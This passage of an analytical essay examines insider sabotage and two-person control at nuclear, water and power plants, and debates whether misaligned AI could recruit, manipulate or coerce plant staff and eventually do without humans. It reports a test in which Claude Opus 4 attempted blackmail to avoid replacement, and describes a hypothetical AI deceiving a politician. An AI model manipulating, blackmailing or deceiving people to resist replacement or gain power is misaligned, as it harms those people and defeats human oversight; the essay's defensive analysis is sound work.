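The third reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Norman compares it to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. The managers of a well-guarded site might take on more dangerous work and end up no safer.

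How much these effects matter depends on how strong they are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked Sagan's illustration of shirking. Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 percent, or 5 percent, of its current level. If a force of *n* guards fails only when all of them fail independently, its effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the effectiveness of each guard. The three assumptions then give these results:

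| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15% (Bunn) | Each loses 5% (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds Sagan's version less plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think that guards beyond the fifth are useless. But he concedes that no public data show which curve is right. The second guard helps in all three versions, so the table is a reason to doubt that a third or fourth person will add much, but not a reason to abandon two-person control.

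Larger forces have other advantages. A site with few guards may not have enough people to put two on every critical task, as Bunn points out, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among five. But he also adds a worry to Sagan's, that managers who need guards quickly may shorten training, rush background checks or make the existing guards work longer hours. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that this happened at certain American nuclear plants after 2001.

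Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a site that has eight guards and needs ten, where managers keep hiring until they feel secure. Of the three, only infiltration reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration worse, while overcompensation left the site with so little margin that infiltration became dangerous. Security recovered when managers expanded supervision as fast as they hired guards. Ghaffarzadegan chose the model's numbers and had no data on real guard forces, so the simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent but not that any actual site has passed the point where more guards do harm. Its practical suggestion, that sites hire no faster than they can screen and supervise, is still reasonable because faster hiring brings in people the site knows less about.

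### The reforms after 2014

Defenders of the American system can reply that it has responded to its failures. In 2014, after incidents involving the nuclear forces and their senior leaders, the secretary of defense ordered two reviews, one internal and one independent. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes what the reviews found and what the Pentagon did next.

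The reviews found the reliability programs too complex and burdensome. Inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them instead of on whether their people were reliable. The internal review also found that units had already reported many of the force's wider problems in self-assessments, but that many senior leaders did not know their conclusions. Dumas had described bad news being lost in much the same way 13 years earlier.

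The Pentagon rewrote its guidance around nine essential elements of reliability. Inspectors now spend less time auditing records and more time asking staff what they know and how they would handle specific situations. The Air Force centralized some of the paperwork and moved its security forces into a separate program based on its standards for carrying firearms. At the end of 2016, the separate program covered 36,464 people, and the Personnel Reliability Program covered 10,603 across all the services.

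Simplifying the paperwork does not make it easier to report a friend, but it fits the critics' advice. Bunn and Sagan cite one security expert's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful, and they argue that people faced with senseless rules learn to ignore the useful ones.

Progress was slow at first. By April 2017 the Pentagon had closed 77 of the 247 items it was tracking from the reviews. Officials closed an item only after checking whether the change had addressed the original problem, which is a better standard than counting new rules. But GAO found that officials did not consistently record the risks that the changes might create. For example, extra pay for some nuclear posts could hurt the morale of people who did not qualify for it.

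Officials told GAO in 2016 that measurable improvement would take about three years. They expected to need 15 years, until around 2030, to carry out most of the recommendations and find out whether these had worked. The PRP's rules still include a duty to report colleagues, but a similar duty was in force at Bangor in 1989, so having the rule is weak evidence that people now follow it.

Bunn and Sagan urge managers to test whether staff report warning signs, and to reward those who find weaknesses. They admit that such tests are hard to do well. A fully realistic test could endanger the people taking part, and one that staff know about in advance does not show how they behave on an ordinary day.

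## Would a capable AI change the problem? The opposed views

The failures at Bangor, Fort Hood and Y-12 happened without a clever adversary, and writers on advanced AI disagree about how much a capable AI would add to the problem. Some see the workers in power stations, chip factories and repair crews as a real obstacle to a hostile AI, which could not keep running without them. Others see these workers as the easiest part of the system to attack.

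### An AI that still needs people

*Self-sufficient AI*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), describes a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing even if every human died. This population would need machines to mine quartz, make chips and repair power stations. Until it exists, AI depends on human labor, and the people who supply it can refuse.

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, finds this reassuring. Today's systems need people to supply electricity, hardware and maintenance almost around the clock, so people can simply turn them off. Gyges adds that essential equipment, such as the gear in power substations, is generally off the internet and behind barbed wire and an armed guard. These measures guard against intruders but not insiders. Turning an AI off also requires that the people at the switch know something is wrong and are willing to act.

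In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI's dependence on humans will end. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never comes.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose robots delivered lunches along sidewalks and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots also lack the touch and durability of a human body, and much of what workers know is not in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and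 left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do. She also thinks chip production is so profitable that companies will train AI on what the technicians know, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

For the defense of infrastructure, how many people AI still needs may matter more than when it will need none. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and taking directions from an AI through earpieces, could sustain an AI population whose robots did most of the work. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the tasks that robots cannot do are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, somebody has to be at that mine. He also hoped that people would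 not accept such an arrangement.

Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and Lee agrees. No recruiter could bribe or threaten that many. But Cotra says that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors would matter a great deal. Automation would have turned ordinary jobs into chokepoints. In issue 462 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark treats AI's progress toward self-sufficiency as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing.

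The dependence also protects less than it seems to. An AI that needs the power grid has a reason not to wreck it, but that reason doesn't restrain a criminal group using AI to extort money from a waterworks. Sabotage also takes fewer people than upkeep. One or two employees might be able to damage a power station that needs a whole staff to run.

Some AI safety writers want to use AI's dependence on electricity as a way to control it. A large data center needs land, cooling, substations and usually a grid connection, so it is harder to move than software is to copy. Regulators could allow the connection only if the owners disclose what the site will run and show that its emergency shutdown works. Governments already attach conditions to large users of power for other reasons. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate category for cryptocurrency mining, and Ireland requires new data centers to provide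 new generating capacity.

Companies could avoid such controls by generating their own power or spreading their computing over several sites. The controls would also turn some grid workers into critical operators, since a misaligned AI might try to bribe, threaten or deceive anyone who can cut it off.

### Recruits who might talk

Lee had argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that intelligence alone is not enough to control the world. Control also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers.

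In a reply to a reader, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers trying to build a robot army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for the factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people it hired would figure out what they were building. Some would report it, and the government would probably shut the factory down before the army became dangerous.

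This argument is much stronger for large projects than for small ones. If each recruit independently has a 1 percent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that none of 1,000 recruits does so is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000), but with two recruits it is 98 percent. Lee's objection is therefore a strong one against a secret robot army but not against the recruitment of two operators at one plant, where the defense depends on colleagues and supervisors speaking up, which too few did at Bangor.

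### Persuading people against their own interests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than a skilled person at this kind of recruitment. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". AI far surpasses people at chess because human limits, above all in speed, matter a lot in the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think persuasion is different because its success depends heavily on chance and trained people are already close to the best possible result.

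They also object that people in tests of AI persuasion have too little at stake. Some tests only measure whether a person now believes a claim, and others measure whether the person will make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Neither is close to persuading an operator to risk prison. The objection still applies to the more recent experiments that Clark describes, in which AI out-persuaded elite debaters and professional fundraisers, because the donations came out of a £1 bonus.

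Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are unsure how much their prediction should allow for minor human limits such as impatience. In recruitment, impatience may not be a minor limit. An AI recruiter that is no more eloquent than a person but never tires of the conversation could still have a large advantage over months.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on those capabilities. They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has made rapid progress, and open-ended ones. Winning over an insider looks like an open-ended task, because the recruiter gets few clear signs of progress and may not know whether an operator who seems friendly has already gone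 to the security office.

A utility that is slow to adopt AI gives a misaligned system fewer ways to reach its staff, but it may be just as slow to adopt new protections. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central. Two-person control fits that approach because it does not depend on AI being safe.

### Human helpers for an AI

Holden Karnofsky answered the argument that people could simply unplug a hostile AI in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asked readers to suppose that many AI systems, each about as capable as a remote worker, were coordinating against humanity. Because training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, he estimated that its makers could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times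 the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

These systems would have no bodies, so Karnofsky expected them to recruit people through manipulation, deception, threats and promises of good treatment later. The recruits could rent buildings and servers. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to recognize the danger.

Lee had Karnofsky's essay in mind when he described the suspicious factory workers, but they are partly discussing different kinds of recruits. A neighbor would report someone for assembling weapons but not for renting a warehouse for a client. A plant operator falls between these cases. Most of the job is routine, so an early favor might look harmless, but a second person who understands the work should recognize the damaging act.

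Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, are concerned with AI far more capable than any person. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like modern methods. If AI became that capable, the quality of a site's personnel screening would hardly matter. Karnofsky's argument is more useful for judging such defenses because it assumes only a very large number of AIs with ordinary human skill.

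*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) examines a narrower case, in which a misaligned AI manipulates the staff of the company that built it. The paper sorts the AI's possible methods into incentives, persuasion and deception. Incentives make the desired act worthwhile through a bribe or a threat. Persuasion changes what a person believes or values, and deception creates a false belief, sometimes only by leaving out contrary evidence.

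Bribed, coerced and deceived insiders are familiar from nuclear security, but persuaded insiders are harder to classify. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of employees who come to believe that an AI deserves moral consideration and that the company's safety restrictions are unjust to it. These employees would act in good faith, without the debts, sudden wealth or fear that reliability programs look for.

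The list also shows how much Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction leaves out. A bribe or a threat changes what is in a person's interest, and deception hides what is at stake. The prediction still applies somewhat to bribery, because the operator must decide that the money is worth the risk of prison, but it barely applies to an operator who thinks the task is legitimate.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The result is evidence of what a model may attempt, but because no real engineer was threatened, it doesn't show whether one would give in. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that models probably could not yet sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world.

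Their setting differs from a waterworks in two ways. Employees of an AI company talk to the model every day for work, while many plant operators may not need to. But the company can monitor those conversations, which is one of the defenses they propose. A utility cannot see what its operators read and write at home.

### When trusting the AI makes sense

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about government, argues that trusting a capable AI will usually be in the listener's interest, because its advice will usually be good. On this view, the danger is that the listener will not notice the rare occasion when the advice is false, rather than that the AI will act like a pushy salesman.

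The post describes a hypothetical politician whose AI claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over the next month, a think tank report, remarks from staff and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the accusation, but they trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives only weak arguments. People who refuse to trust such systems would work more slowly and might lose out to people who trust them.

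A similar failure at a plant would be an example of correlated compromise. If both technicians in a pair ask the same AI tool whether an unusual instruction makes sense, the second opinion adds little to the first, and they could approve the same mistake even if both are honest and alert.

Plant operators do have an advantage over politicians, because they can often check a claim about a valve or a tank by looking at a gauge or walking over to it, while there is no comparable test of an adviser's loyalty. Even by the post's account, active suspicion and checking are the hardest human habits for an AI to exploit, and AI is likely to win people over to slightly strange claims, not absurd ones. The post's scenario is also deliberately pessimistic, with an AI that tries hard to deceive and different models that may cooperate. The suggested protections include avoiding large shared memories, which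 would help copies of an AI coordinate, and placing AI systems with conflicting goals where they can expose one another's lies.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would need only a small advantage over people in persuasion to take power. In response to a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back, it points out that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway, so an AI could do the same by backing many promising people and concentrating on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opening, and an AI could wait too. The post also mentions cases, often called AI psychosis, in which people have ruined their lives after long conversations with chatbots.

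A small increase in a recruiter's ability to win people over matters more against two-person control than against one operator. If the two members of a pair are independent, doubling the chance of winning over each quadruples the chance of winning over both. However, the initial chance may be so low that quadrupling it still leaves it very small.

The historical examples are less convincing because they come from the few would-be rulers who succeeded. Backing many people works only when the recruiter can choose whom to back. Chatbot users who lost touch with reality were, in effect, the most susceptible members of an enormous audience. A recruiter who needs a particular plant can try only its operators, and screening may already have removed the most vulnerable. The chances are much better if any of several thousand plants will do.

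One reader of the post suggested that superhuman persuasion might come late, because evolution has honed people's skill at persuasion in a way that it never honed their skill at mathematics. Another pointed out that cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. But a third thought that an AI could act as a shared intermediary for people who don't trust one another. That could make it easier to collude, which is difficult partly because each conspirator has to find out whether the other is willing.

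### A spy service and an AI as recruiters

Spy services do not publish what an approach costs them, so the comparison below rests on general reasoning.

| | Human spy service | AI recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per approach | A trained officer's time, travel and cover | Computing time; any bribe costs as much as before |
| Patience | Can last years, but officers change posts and budgets run out | Can last years if the system stays in operation |
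| Contacts at once | Few for each officer | Potentially thousands |
| Memory | Files, and what one officer passes on to the next | Complete transcripts, which copies can share if they have common storage |
| Risk of arrest | Officers risk prison or expulsion | None for the software, but its human directors and recruits still risk prison |

The number of contacts is probably the largest difference, because an AI recruiter could afford to fail with almost everyone.

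How much operators' reports help depends on how quickly the defenders act on them. As an invented example, suppose that one operator in 1,000 would agree to an approach and one in 20 would report it. If the recruiter contacts operators one at a time and the first report ends the campaign, the chance of winning anyone over first is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 percent, however long the list of targets. If the recruiter contacts 1,000 operators before anyone acts on a report, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. About 50 others would report the approach, but their reports would help only if the sites shared them quickly. An operator who agreed would still have to get past a second person.

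An AI recruiter's other advantages also have limits. Complete transcripts help it remember a target's worries, but investigators who obtain them can use them as evidence. Copies of one model may write in similar ways, so a single reported approach could help defenders recognize others. Software can't be arrested, but the person being recruited must still consider their job, their family and a possible prison sentence.

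### The questions that divide them

Neither side's case is complete without answers to several narrower questions.

- Can an outsider turn both members of a pair? Lee would expect each additional recruit to be another person who might talk. Those who fear AI recruiters reply that the same system could work on both, or deceive both without either knowing.
- Would anyone notice a bribe or a threat in time? A payment may leave few signs before the damage happens.
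- Can a recruiter who never meets an operator win enough trust to matter? Karnofsky assumes that AI systems could find allies over the internet, while some doubters think that persuasion depends heavily on physical presence.
- How persuasive is AI when the listener has a lot to lose? Narayanan and Kapoor predict no meaningful advantage over trained people, and experiments with small stakes cannot settle the matter.
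- Does a recruiter need a willing insider at all? One of Lee's readers argued that an AI could do harm by subverting systems from which millions of people already take directions. If an operator cannot tell a forged order from a real one, loyalty is no protection.
- Does approaching thousands of people produce more recruits or more warnings? The answer depends partly on whether utilities can screen, watch and inform workforces far larger than the one that handles nuclear weapons.

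## What insiders have done to water, power and industrial plants

The value of a single recruit to a criminal group, a state or a misaligned AI depends on how much damage one person inside a plant can do. One insider delayed a nuclear power station by a year and a half, and another apparently cost a Belgian utility almost €140 million in under an hour. No insider described below released radiation or is known to have killed anyone, and some of the incidents may not have involved an insider.

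### Koeberg, 1982

In December 1982 four mines exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station nearing completion north of Cape Town. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked for one of the contractors, had planted them for the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The ANC wanted to strike before workers loaded the reactors with fuel. Wilkinson set the mines to explode on a weekend, when the site would be nearly empty, and nobody was hurt. The attack caused 450 to 500 million rand of damage and delayed the plant by 18 months, according to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015).

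Wilkinson had got the job without a background check. Van Wyk thinks a check would have revealed his opposition to nuclear power and his desertion from the army in Angola, although the army never prosecuted him. He later moved to a job mapping the plant's pipes, which took him into its most sensitive areas. In the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*, Wilkinson recalls denouncing the government and its nuclear program over drinks at the site's bar, but nobody raised an alarm. Managers tightened security in 1982 after intruders twice entered the security zone, but Wilkinson was one of about 5,000 people who worked on the site.

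Wilkinson's girlfriend, Heather Gray, persuaded him to steal a set of building plans, and the couple took them to the ANC in Zimbabwe. Its officials feared a trap, so they vetted him and had Soviet and Western scientists check the plans. Wilkinson assumed that someone else would carry out the attack, and says he was shocked when the ANC official Mac Maharaj suggested that he do it. He agreed, went back to work and traveled to Swaziland once a month to plan the attack with an ANC commander. Although the ANC had not sought him out, the Truth Commission's *Decision* (1999), which granted him amnesty, describes him as a member of the ANC's armed wing who acted under orders.

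Maharaj said the ANC chose Wilkinson over a trained guerrilla because he could reach the plant's most vulnerable points, while a small rocket fired from outside would have done very little damage. An attack in France that year supports his reasoning. A Swiss activist fired five rocket-propelled grenades at the unfinished Superphénix reactor, and the two that hit it caused only minor damage. But outsiders were sometimes more effective. Basque separatists repeatedly bombed Spain's unfinished Lemoniz plant, killing three workers, and the plant never opened.

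The police never suspected Wilkinson, and he believes this was because he is white. He had given notice months earlier, and his colleagues threw him a farewell party on the day he planted the last mine. The public learned his name only in 1995, when a newspaper published his story.

### Doel, 2014

Belgian investigators never identified the person who sabotaged the Doel nuclear plant. On August 5, 2014, somebody opened a valve by hand, drained the lubricating oil from the fourth reactor's turbine and disguised what they had done. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that the oil ran out in 37 minutes. The turbine seized before staff could stop it.

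The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant. Belgium's nuclear regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public, according to World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine*. However, the reactor stayed shut until late December, while the country struggled to find enough electricity. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, later put the repairs and lost production together at almost €140 million.

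Prosecutors concluded that the culprit had to be an employee or subcontractor of the operator, Engie, because only they could enter that area. They also thought others might have helped. Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* reports that in November 2019 the police were still asking the public to identify a man in a composite portrait. According to BRF, the search was hard to narrow because the plant had too few cameras and had not closely matched each employee's badge to the areas that person needed. Prosecutors closed the file in 2022.

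The motive is also unknown. Investigators considered both terrorism and a grudge against management, and no group ever claimed the attack. Ten years after the sabotage, the energy expert Alex Polfliet argued in a book that the plant had a wider security problem. He says someone had already tried to sabotage pumps there twice in the preceding weeks, and that two employees had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State. In the months after the sabotage, the plant dismissed workers, reportedly about 60, over security concerns. BRF finds this worrying but says it proves nothing.

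The regulator responded with a form of two-person control, a "four eyes" rule that let employees at both Belgian nuclear plants enter certain areas only in pairs. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports that the plants also had to add cameras and change their badge system. A companion would have made it much harder to open the valve unnoticed. Even if the companion had helped, investigators could have started with a short list of pairs instead of a large part of the workforce. The American bankers of 1904 had also wanted a second person at the vault partly to serve as a witness.

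### Former staff at water utilities

Several people who attacked water systems had already left their jobs. Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire, a council on the coast of Queensland, Australia. He resigned and applied for a job with the council, which turned him down. In early 2000 he sent false commands to the pumping stations by radio, and about 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. Engineers at first treated the faults as breakdowns. Police caught Boden in April when they stopped his car and found the radio equipment in it, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

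An employee of a rural water district in Kansas used to log in from home to monitor the plant after hours. In March 2019, about two months after he resigned, he logged in again and shut down some of the processes that clean and disinfect the water. He told investigators that he had been drunk and remembered nothing, and he pleaded guilty in 2021. In 2023, federal prosecutors charged a former employee of the contractor that ran the water plant in Discovery Bay, California, with removing essential software from the plant's network after he resigned.

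A second person in the control room could not have stopped any of these acts, because one person could carry them out from elsewhere. Canceling the Kansas employee's access on his last day would have been cheaper and more effective.

### Sabotage that may not have been sabotage

In late October 2012, staff at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, found coolant in the oil of an emergency generator. The generator would have failed if the plant had needed it. Both reactors were already shut down. The operator told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its internal investigation had found evidence of potential tampering, but the operator's spokeswoman called the evidence "not conclusive", according to the Associated Press's *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012).

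It is safer to treat the San Onofre case as unexplained, because investigators had not publicly established that anyone tampered with the generator, let alone why. Bunn and Sagan call it "apparent insider sabotage" and suggest that whoever did it, like the Koeberg bomber, wanted to send a message to management, but the Koeberg bomber's message was for the government.

The evidence for an insider is also thin in the attack on Metcalf, an electrical substation near San Jose, California. In 2013 someone cut communication lines there and fired about 120 rifle shots, disabling 17 transformers and causing an estimated $15 million in damage. Utility Dive reported that the FBI thought a disgruntled former employee was the most likely culprit, because no terrorist group had claimed the attack and there was no sign of a political motive. Those facts make a group seeking publicity less likely, but they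 are weak evidence that the attacker was a former employee rather than an outsider.

Officials sometimes withdraw or soften their first account of who caused an incident. In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison Oldsmar's water supply by raising the level of a treatment chemical. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably done it by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In South Africa, the ANC claimed a fire at Koeberg in July 1982 because its own operation was already under way. The plant's managers rejected the claim, and van Wyk doubts that the ANC was behind the security breaches earlier that year.

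Plant staff can also make the opposite mistake and overlook tampering. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 96-71* (1996) describes how workers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania found a safety valve in the wrong position with its chain cut during a check in July 1995. They assumed somebody had left it that way by accident. Senior managers heard about it four days later, and the plant took six days to decide it could not rule out tampering.

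At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1996, staff found two wrongly adjusted relief valves and concluded that poor maintenance was the more likely cause. They meant to alert the security force but did not. Two months later they discovered that somebody had deliberately damaged 11 locks in vital areas, and they found three more cases in August. The valve and lock problems may have been unrelated, but the commission warned that the longer staff wait to tell security, the harder it is to find out who was responsible.

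### What the counts can and cannot support

The largest count of such events at American reactors comes from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study cited by Bunn and Sagan. It identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, or between four and five a year, and attributed most of them to insiders. Some of the 32 may have been mistakes, but the count may also omit sabotage that staff took for an accident, such as a valve left in the wrong position.

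The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 83-27* (1983) describes two events, neither with a proven motive. At one plant, somebody apparently caused a pump to shut down, and the operator thought a labor dispute might explain it. At another, a worker on a routine round at 1 a.m. found a closed valve that had disabled an emergency cooling system. Staff had last confirmed the valve was open at about 4:30 the previous afternoon, so the plant may have lacked that protection for more than eight hours.

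Both notices concern equipment in the wrong state, not a release of radiation. *Nuclear plant security*, a trade journal article, makes the same point about the evidence available when the commission began warning utilities. It describes the likely saboteur as a disgruntled or vengeful employee with less than two years of service who acts on impulse. It also repeats a warning from the commission's insider research against trusting long-serving staff without question.

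In one proven case from those years, two trainee operators worked together to damage unused fuel at the Surry plant in Virginia in 1979. They said they had wanted to expose the plant's poor security. According to The Texas Observer (1981), the commission rejected most of their claims, and both went to prison. They seem to have shared a complaint about the plant, which makes collusion much easier than a stranger's offer of money does.

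In a 2008 study of a larger set of insider IT sabotage cases, Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak of Carnegie Mellon University found that 92 percent of the insiders attacked after a negative event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Supervisors or coworkers had already been concerned about the behavior of 97 percent of the insiders. If those figures held for all saboteurs, an employer that listened to its staff could expect some warning of almost every attack.

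But the cases that researchers can study are not a random sample. The university's collection has since grown to more than 3,000 insider incidents, but it includes only those in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, according to Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. That standard would exclude the Doel saboteur, and also Wilkinson, who received amnesty without facing trial.

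This can distort the results a great deal, because an employee who has already caused concern is an obvious suspect. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 saboteurs worried their colleagues beforehand. If the authorities convict 60 percent of those 50 but only 2 percent of the others, 30 of the 31 people convicted will have caused concern. A researcher using court files would then find a share of 97 percent, although the true share among all saboteurs was 50 percent.

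Hindsight adds to the problem, because colleagues search their memories for odd remarks after an attack but not after an ordinary week. The percentages also leave out everyone who had a bad year at work and did no harm. If a utility with 10,000 employees had one saboteur and 500 people who had worried a supervisor, at least 499 of those 500 would be harmless.

Better reporting would help. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely share accounts of safety incidents but have no comparable system for security incidents. Companies also have a reason to deal quietly with an employee whose conduct embarrasses them.

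Even a perfect sample of past saboteurs would be a poor guide to insiders recruited by someone else. Most of the saboteurs acted alone, and their known motives were usually a grievance or commitment to a cause. A bribed employee may have no grievance, and a deceived one has nothing to hide, so the 92 and 97 percent figures are very weak evidence of how often such people would show warning signs. The Koeberg case is the closest to recruitment by an outside organization, but Wilkinson already opposed the government and went looking for the people who recruited him.

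The damage figures are more useful, because a ruined turbine costs the same whether the person who ruined it was angry, paid or deceived. They may understate the damage a recruit with expert help could do. The ANC had specialists examine the plans, discussed the targets with Wilkinson and supplied the mines. An employee acting on impulse would have no such help. But Wilkinson, who shared the ANC's cause, still did not want to hurt anybody, and an employee motivated only by money might refuse once the likely harm became clear.

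## Can two people be turned at once?

Two-person control works best against a lone insider. It can fail if the two people conspire, if someone threatens or deceives them both, or if one is corrupt and the other careless.

### Robberies that beat two keyholders

The thieves in the 1855 gold robbery got their copies of the two keys in different ways. According to Pedersen, a railway employee gave a career criminal a wax impression of the London key. The criminal made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which was kept in an unlocked cupboard. Investigators caught nobody, but the criminal confessed 16 months later to take revenge on a fellow conspirator.

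Corruption exposed one key and carelessness exposed the other. These separate failures would have been very unlikely to coincide by accident, but the thief had planned the robbery in detail and went after both keys. Multiplying two small probabilities makes sense for accidents but understates the risk from an adversary who can keep trying.

On November 26, 1983, six armed, masked men entered a warehouse near London's Heathrow Airport owned by the security company Brink's-Mat. Only two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew a different part of its combination. The robbers threatened to kill the guards, both gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. One of the employees who seemed to be a victim could not have opened the vault, but had given the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm system and the identities of the two guards they had to threaten.

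In December 2004, robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. On a Sunday night the robbers, some dressed as police officers, went to the homes of two officials, Chris Ward and his supervisor Kevin McMullan. They held Ward's family and kidnapped McMullan's wife. On Monday the two men went to work, waited until their colleagues left at six o'clock and let the robbers in.

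Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly and called the kidnapping of his family a sham. Ward denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008, as Bunn and Sagan report. A coerced insider and a willing one can be hard to tell apart afterward, because both provide the same access.

In both robberies, the gang chose its victims because they were the two people who could open the vault. The second keyholder added little protection, since the gang only had to threaten one more person. Bunn and Sagan point out that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. They also cite an earlier study of major crimes, which concluded that this kind of coercion often succeeds. However, both robberies required several people on the spot who were ready to use violence, and an AI system would have to find such people before it could do the same.

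### Two guards with the same grievance

Two Sikh guards killed Indira Gandhi after her crackdown on Sikh separatists, and nobody is known to have threatened them. One was her longtime favorite, but the other had recently joined her security staff. A crackdown like that can change many people's loyalties in the same week, including the loyalties of people who had nothing to hide when investigators checked their backgrounds.

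Indira Gandhi's assassination by two of her guards shows that two trusted colleagues, one long-serving and one new, can turn together, probably for the same reason. A pay cut or a bitter strike might have a similar but milder effect on power station operators. The assassination did not defeat two-person control, however, because either guard could have shot Gandhi alone.

### How often insiders conspire

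In *Insider Crime* (1990), Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues at the research institute RAND studied 62 crimes by employees against their employers. They chose crimes that resembled possible attacks on American nuclear weapons facilities. Bunn and Sagan, citing this study, say that conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of the cases.

The study's own counts are higher. In 12 of the 62 crimes (19 percent), insiders conspired only with one another. In another 32, insiders worked with outsiders, and eight of these involved more than one insider. Lone insiders committed the other 18. In total, 20 crimes (32 percent) involved more than one insider.

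Neither percentage is the chance that a pair of operators will conspire. Hoffman and colleagues began with 97 incidents and dropped 22, mostly because there was too little information or the crime was unsolved. They dropped another 13 because the employers, many of them banks and armored-car companies, would not cooperate. They warn that the sample cannot support predictions, and none of the organizations had security equal to a nuclear site's. The sample also leaves out every employee who refused a colleague's suggestion to commit a crime.

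Most of the insiders who conspired with one another did not need a partner to reach what they stole. Hoffman and colleagues think they wanted psychological support, in the spirit of "I'll do it if you will." Only two of the 12 conspiracies, both at post offices, depended on a particular person's help. In one, a supervisor who was supposed to check the clerks' cash at the end of each day signed false totals instead, and the group of eight took $104,500. This pattern matters most for two-person control because the supervisor had joined the clerks he was supposed to check.

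Ten of the 12 conspiracies also went on for some time, while most of the crimes that insiders committed with outsiders were single events. At one branch of a Federal Reserve bank, 11 of the 16 employees in the coin department stole more than $60,000 over two years before a routine audit caught them. At least 50 US Marines helped steal military equipment. When other workers learned that baggage handlers at an airline were smuggling cocaine, the smugglers frightened them into silence.

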